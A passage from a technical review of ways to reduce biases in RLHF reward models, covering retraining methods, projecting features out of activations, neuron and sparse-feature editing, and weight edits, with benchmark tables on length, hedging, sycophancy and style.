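| ODIN, OpenAssistant | 70.1 → 69.2% | 86.8 → 82.4% | 39.3 → 45.4% | 0.45 → −0.03 | 0.85 → 0.82 |
| ODIN, Anthropic dialogues (Qwen2.5-7B) | 70.1 → 70.1% | 80.7 → 78.6% | 56.9 → 59.5% | not reported | 1.04 → 1.03 |
| FiMi-RM, Anthropic dialogues (Qwen2.5-7B) | 70.1 → 69.8% | 80.7 → 73.6% | 56.9 → 65.7% | not reported | 1.04 → 1.04 |
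| FiMi-RM, Anthropic dialogues (Gemma2-9B) | 66.4 → 67.3% | 80.9 → 69.1% | 47.6 → 66.4% | not reported | 0.81 → 0.92 |
| Balanced data, WebGPT | 62.2 → 59.1% | 80.6 → 55.7% | 35.8 → 62.8% | 0.51 → −0.11 | 0.50 → 0.47 |
| ODIN, WebGPT | 62.2 → 57.9% | 80.6 → 54.9% | 35.8 → 61.0% | 0.51 → −0.07 | 0.50 → 0.40 |
| ALBM, WebGPT | 62.2 → 63.2% | 80.6 → 69.5% | 35.8 → 53.5% | 0.51 → −0.02 | 0.50 → 0.60 |

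In every row, accuracy rises where people preferred the shorter answer and falls where they preferred the longer one. The last column gives a rough check on whether anything else improved. It is a measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(accuracy, longer preferred) + z(accuracy, shorter preferred),

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. If the longer answer's lead is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, taking a fixed amount off every longer answer lowers one term and raises the other equally, so d′ stays the same. It rises only if the reward model gets better at telling the two groups apart.

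By this measure, ODIN, balancing and FiMi-RM with Qwen were little better than a shift towards shorter answers, or slightly worse. ALBM and FiMi-RM with Gemma seem to have learned something beyond that shift. The same calculation on RM-Bench's easy and hard pairs, whose labels reflect correctness rather than taste, also supports a mild penalty. In the planted-phrase experiment, DIR's length penalty raised d′ from 0.97 to 1.06. Raising λ from 1 to 10 in the main experiment lowered d′ from 1.17 to 1.04.

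Losing accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer isn't always a fault, since length may have swayed those people too. But some of the loss carries over to the policies. Bu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the policy trained on each corrected reward with one trained on the ordinary reward. On questions where people had preferred the longer answer, the ODIN policy won 26% of comparisons and lost 40%, while the ALBM policy won 40% and lost 30%. On the other questions, both won more often than they lost.

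ODIN did better when its developers, Chen and colleagues, tested it. They asked eight students to compare answers from policies with the same average answer length, so that length couldn't decide the result. In every comparison, the students preferred the ODIN policies to ones trained with a fixed length penalty, although each comparison covered only 60 prompts.

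## Projecting a feature out of the network's activations

Retraining a reward model takes data and computing time. A cheaper option is to change what a finished model computes. A typical reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the last hidden state h, and a final linear layer with weights w turns that list into the score:

r = w · h + b.

Post-hoc calibration subtracts a function of the answer's length from the reward r. Projection instead finds the direction in the activations h along which long and short answers differ, and removes the component of h along that direction before the last layer computes the score.

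### Finding and deleting the direction

Fein and colleagues call their version of this mechanistic reward shaping. They take answers with the feature and answers without it, average the hidden states in each group, and compute

p = (mean h with the feature − mean h without it), rescaled to length 1.

They then replace every hidden state with

h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α = 1 deletes the direction completely. Substituting h′ into the formula for the score gives

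r′ = r − α(w · p)(p · h).

The correction is therefore still a subtraction from the score. The amount depends on p · h, an internal measure of length, and on w · p, how much the score rises with that measure. If the model penalises length, w · p is negative and the deletion raises the scores of long answers. A developer doesn't need to know in advance whether the model favours or penalises length.

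Suppose h contains only two numbers, and let w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0. Subtracting the concise correct answer's hidden state from the verbose answer's gives (0.6, 0.8), which is already a unit vector, so p = (0.6, 0.8) and w · p = 1.

| Answer | h | Score | Score after deleting p | Score after a least-squares correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Verbose, correct | (2.6, 1.8) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
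| Concise, incorrect | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Deleting p gives the two correct answers the same score, as intended. But it also cuts the concise correct answer's lead over the incorrect one from 1.0 to 0.4, because correctness overlaps with the deleted direction.

### How this differs from a least-squares residual

The last column comes from regressing the score on a yes-or-no label for verbosity, using the two correct answers. Every concise answer gains 0.5 and every verbose answer loses 0.5, so the lead over the incorrect answer stays at 1.0. Regressing each number in h on the label and scoring the residuals gives the same result, because the last layer is linear. In a blog post on Oracle LEACE, the research group EleutherAI shows that replacing the activations with these residuals is the smallest change that removes their correlation with the label.

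Unlike a residual, a projection can treat answers of the same length differently. This could help if the network represents padding differently from useful detail. The projection does harm if the direction it removes overlaps with quality, as in the example.

*LEACE* (2023), which that post builds on, proves that two groups have the same average activation if and only if no linear classifier can separate them better than a constant guess. Deleting the difference of means makes the averages equal on the data used to compute it. The smallest edit that does this also accounts for correlations among the numbers in h, so it generally differs from the perpendicular deletion used here. In one experiment, removing information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with the smallest edit, and to 3.24 with a method that ignores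 those correlations. The smallest edit may therefore avoid some of the side effects of mechanistic reward shaping.

### Length bias on school maths problems

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect one (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context, to an average of 477 words.

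The length direction is the difference between the activations for verbose and concise *correct* solutions. Using only correct solutions helps hold quality fixed, whereas a direction computed from long and short answers in general would also include whatever makes longer answers better or worse. Correctness isn't all of quality, since a learner may benefit from the extra explanation, but the stated goal is only that verbosity alone should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer.

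The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the deletion. A model with no length bias would have the same accuracy in both columns.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
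| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the classic bias toward long answers. It performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths and appeared accurate only when the correct one was much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias, losing between 7 and 25 points when the correct solution is verbose. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect. Part of the gap may come from errors that the small Llama model introduced while rewriting.

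Deleting the feature closes most of the gap for four of the five models but does little for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. DeBERTa still scores around chance in both columns, because removing a bias doesn't improve a model's ability to do maths.

### Effects on RewardBench 2

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues considered a loss of less than 5 percentage points acceptable, because 5 points is roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. Their test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more (p < 0.001), but the margin is generous, since a loss of that size could move a model from first place to fifth. Accuracy fell most for DeBERTa (26.4% to 24.2%, both close to guessing) and the AllenAI model (79.8% to 77.9%), the two models that had the largest length biases. The two 8B Skywork models lost no accuracy.

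DeBERTa's correlation between score and length on this benchmark fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The direction came only from maths problems, so this is good evidence that it generalises. In the newer models the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.47 beforehand, and deleting the direction *raised* it slightly, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model, as one would expect from removing a penalty on length. Because these pooled correlations are positive, a curve fitted to the same scores would have made the existing penalty on verbosity worse.

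Removing directions also shrinks the differences between scores. In Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B, better answers originally outscored worse ones by an average of 10.7. Removing the length direction reduced that gap only to 10.1, but removing the directions for hedging and answer position as well reduced it to 5.5. Without rescaling the scores, the larger reduction would act roughly like doubling the KL penalty.

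### Hedging and answer position

For hedging, the paired answers differ only in whether they begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Keeping the question and answer the same avoids a confound, since models hedge more on questions they get wrong. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Projecting out the hedging feature brought each model's average accuracy to within 4 points of its accuracy without hedging.

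The edit seems to have removed a general penalty on hedging but left some information about how sure the model should be. Before the edit, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B nearly always scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. After the edit, it still did so 74% of the time on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, but only 23% of the time on questions where it ranked them wrongly.

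Deleting the whole direction can also remove too much. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a stated confidence of low, medium or high to each answer and measured how well the confidence level a reward model preferred correlated with the answer's correctness. In Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B, this correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α = 1 but fell to 0.01 with α = 1.5. In Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 with α = 1. The strength of the edit therefore has to be chosen for each reward model, as λ does in a fixed length penalty.

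Answer position should be an easy case, because an option is no better for being listed first. Computing a direction for each of the positions A to D and deleting all four reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3 on four-option GSM8K questions. The newer models improved little or not at all. For instance, the standard deviation went from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B and from 7.6 to 7.7 for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B.

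### Agreement with the user

The method failed for sycophancy. In this test, the user's message suggests an answer that may be right or wrong. Before any edit, the five reward models preferred a wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, even though the test used only questions that each model got right without one.

Fein and colleagues deleted the direction separating answers that agree with the user from answers that don't. On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, this cut Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B's harmful agreement from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut helpful agreement, where a correct suggestion leads the model to the right answer on a question it would otherwise miss, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On the maths questions, the AllenAI model's harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

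A direction that represents agreement with the user doesn't encode whether the user is right, so projecting it out lowers the reward for agreement even when the user is correct. A fixed penalty per word has a similar effect, lowering the reward for useful content as well as padding.

### Author-model style

A reward model may also favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. To measure this for a language model m, Fein and colleagues calculated how predictable each answer is to m compared with other models:

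Δs = (log-probability per byte under m) − (median of the same quantity under the other models).

They correlated Δs with the reward over 4,800 answers, using ten language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value for each reward model, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that was relatively predictable to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

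These correlations don't control for quality. Three of the newer reward models gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2, but a perfect reward model might do the same, because Llama 2 is an older and weaker model. Fein and colleagues judge that a simple global correction, such as deleting one direction, cannot work for style, because the style signal is entangled with content and may depend on the prompt. This entanglement also makes it hard to tell how much of the correlation is bias.

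### Testing whether one direction is enough

They also ran iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to separate two groups of answers from their hidden states, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and trains a second classifier on what remains. The table gives the range of AUC over the five reward models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Groups to separate | First classifier | After deleting one direction |
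|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedged and direct | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Answer positions | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Harmful and helpful agreement | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Author-model styles | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

The agreement result is consistent with the failure above, since even the first classifier could barely tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement in most of the models. For style, deleting one direction reduced separation almost to chance, much as it did for hedging, so the figures give little support to the view that style needs several directions.

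The highest figure remaining for length after the deletion is 0.77, for Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B. Fein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that this small model encodes length along several directions. However, the test deletes the classifier's direction rather than the difference of means. By the theorem in *LEACE*, if the test had deleted the difference of means, no linear classifier could have detected length afterward, at least on the same data.

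### CIRM: resetting individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues edit single neurons throughout the network instead of a direction in the last hidden state. Their method, CIRM, targets five features: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks, and the share of the answer's words that also appear in the prompt. It has three steps:

1. On 500 RewardBench items, compute the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and each feature.
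2. For each feature, select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest.
3. When scoring new answers, set the selected neurons to their median values.

If m stands for the selected neurons and m\* for their medians, the model compares two answers by

r(x₁, m\*) − r(x₂, m\*).

This is a controlled direct effect, the same quantity that length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates by regression, except that the edit holds fixed the neurons associated with length rather than length itself. Selecting neurons by pooled correlation may also include some that respond to good content, so Shinoda and colleagues chose k for each feature by performance on the same 500 items. This search selected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX.

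Such small edits have small effects. On RM-Bench, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% when the right answer had the plainer style, and fell by half a point when it had the more elaborate style. FsfairX moved slightly in the wrong direction. The method avoids the fitted curve's overcorrection mainly because it corrects very little.

The policies trained with DPO on the edited scores did somewhat better. With FsfairX, the ordinary win rate rose from 49.7% to 51.2% for Llama and from 58.6% to 60.5% for Gemma. But the edited FsfairX scored the longer answer higher in 63.4% of training pairs, up from 63.2% before the edit, so a weaker length bias can't explain these gains.

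### SteerRM: switching off sparse features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. One feature they found responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown and then remove only the markup. For each feature, they measured how much more active it was in the markdown version, and favoured features where this difference was large and consistent across pairs. They set the ten best features to zero in the first ten layers. Because the wording is the same within each pair, this is a better basis for selecting features than the correlations in CIRM.

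| RM-Bench accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM, GRM | 86.7 → 86.2% | 71.5 → 71.9% | 45.7 → 47.6% | 41.0 → 38.6 |
| CIRM, FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0% | 75.7 → 75.7% | 49.8 → 49.0% | 38.6 → 39.9 |
| SteerRM, average of six Llama-based models | 88.1 → 83.0% | 74.2 → 73.1% | 46.2 → 53.5% | 41.9 → 29.5 |

SteerRM has a clearer effect, raising hard accuracy by 7.3 points while lowering easy accuracy by 5.1 and normal accuracy by about 1. Most of the gap between easy and hard accuracy remains, perhaps because RM-Bench's elaborate answers are also longer, and removing markdown features wouldn't correct for length.

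Reusing the features on other models was riskier. When Sun and colleagues applied the ten features from a Skywork model to Tulu-3, hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4% and easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%.

They also tested polite phrases, such as "glad to help", which relate to the stock phrases discussed earlier. Adding them to the wrong answers in 200 pairs lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%. Because the phrases appeared only in wrong answers, a model that had begun to penalise politeness would also do well on this test.

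Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary, because a simpler edit reduced average accuracy to between 48% and 60%. That edit subtracted the average difference between markdown and plain text from the hidden states at each edited layer. Unlike the projection used in mechanistic reward shaping, it shifts every answer by the same vector, whether or not the answer contains markdown. In the last hidden state, such a shift would lower all scores equally and change no ranking. In earlier layers, it passes through the rest of the network, and repeating it at several layers probably removes much of the same difference many times. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that deleting a direction from the last hidden state would fail.

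### Choosing which features to remove

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, return to the last layer and edit its weights:

w′ = w − λ · [(w · C) / (C · C)] · C.

C is the covariance between the hidden state and an internal measure of an attribute, such as length or confidence. Setting λ = 1 has the same effect on scores as deleting the direction C from every hidden state. For each attribute, they choose the λ that changes the scores most while keeping accuracy loss on held-out preference pairs within a set limit.

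For a new dataset, the method automatically selects attributes based on how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much the edit would change the scores. Combining several edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8% across five reward models. Accuracy on hard comparisons alone can't reveal overcorrection, as the fitted length curve showed with FsfairX. The selection also uses no preference labels from the new dataset, so it can pick an attribute that strongly affects the scores because that attribute makes the answers better.
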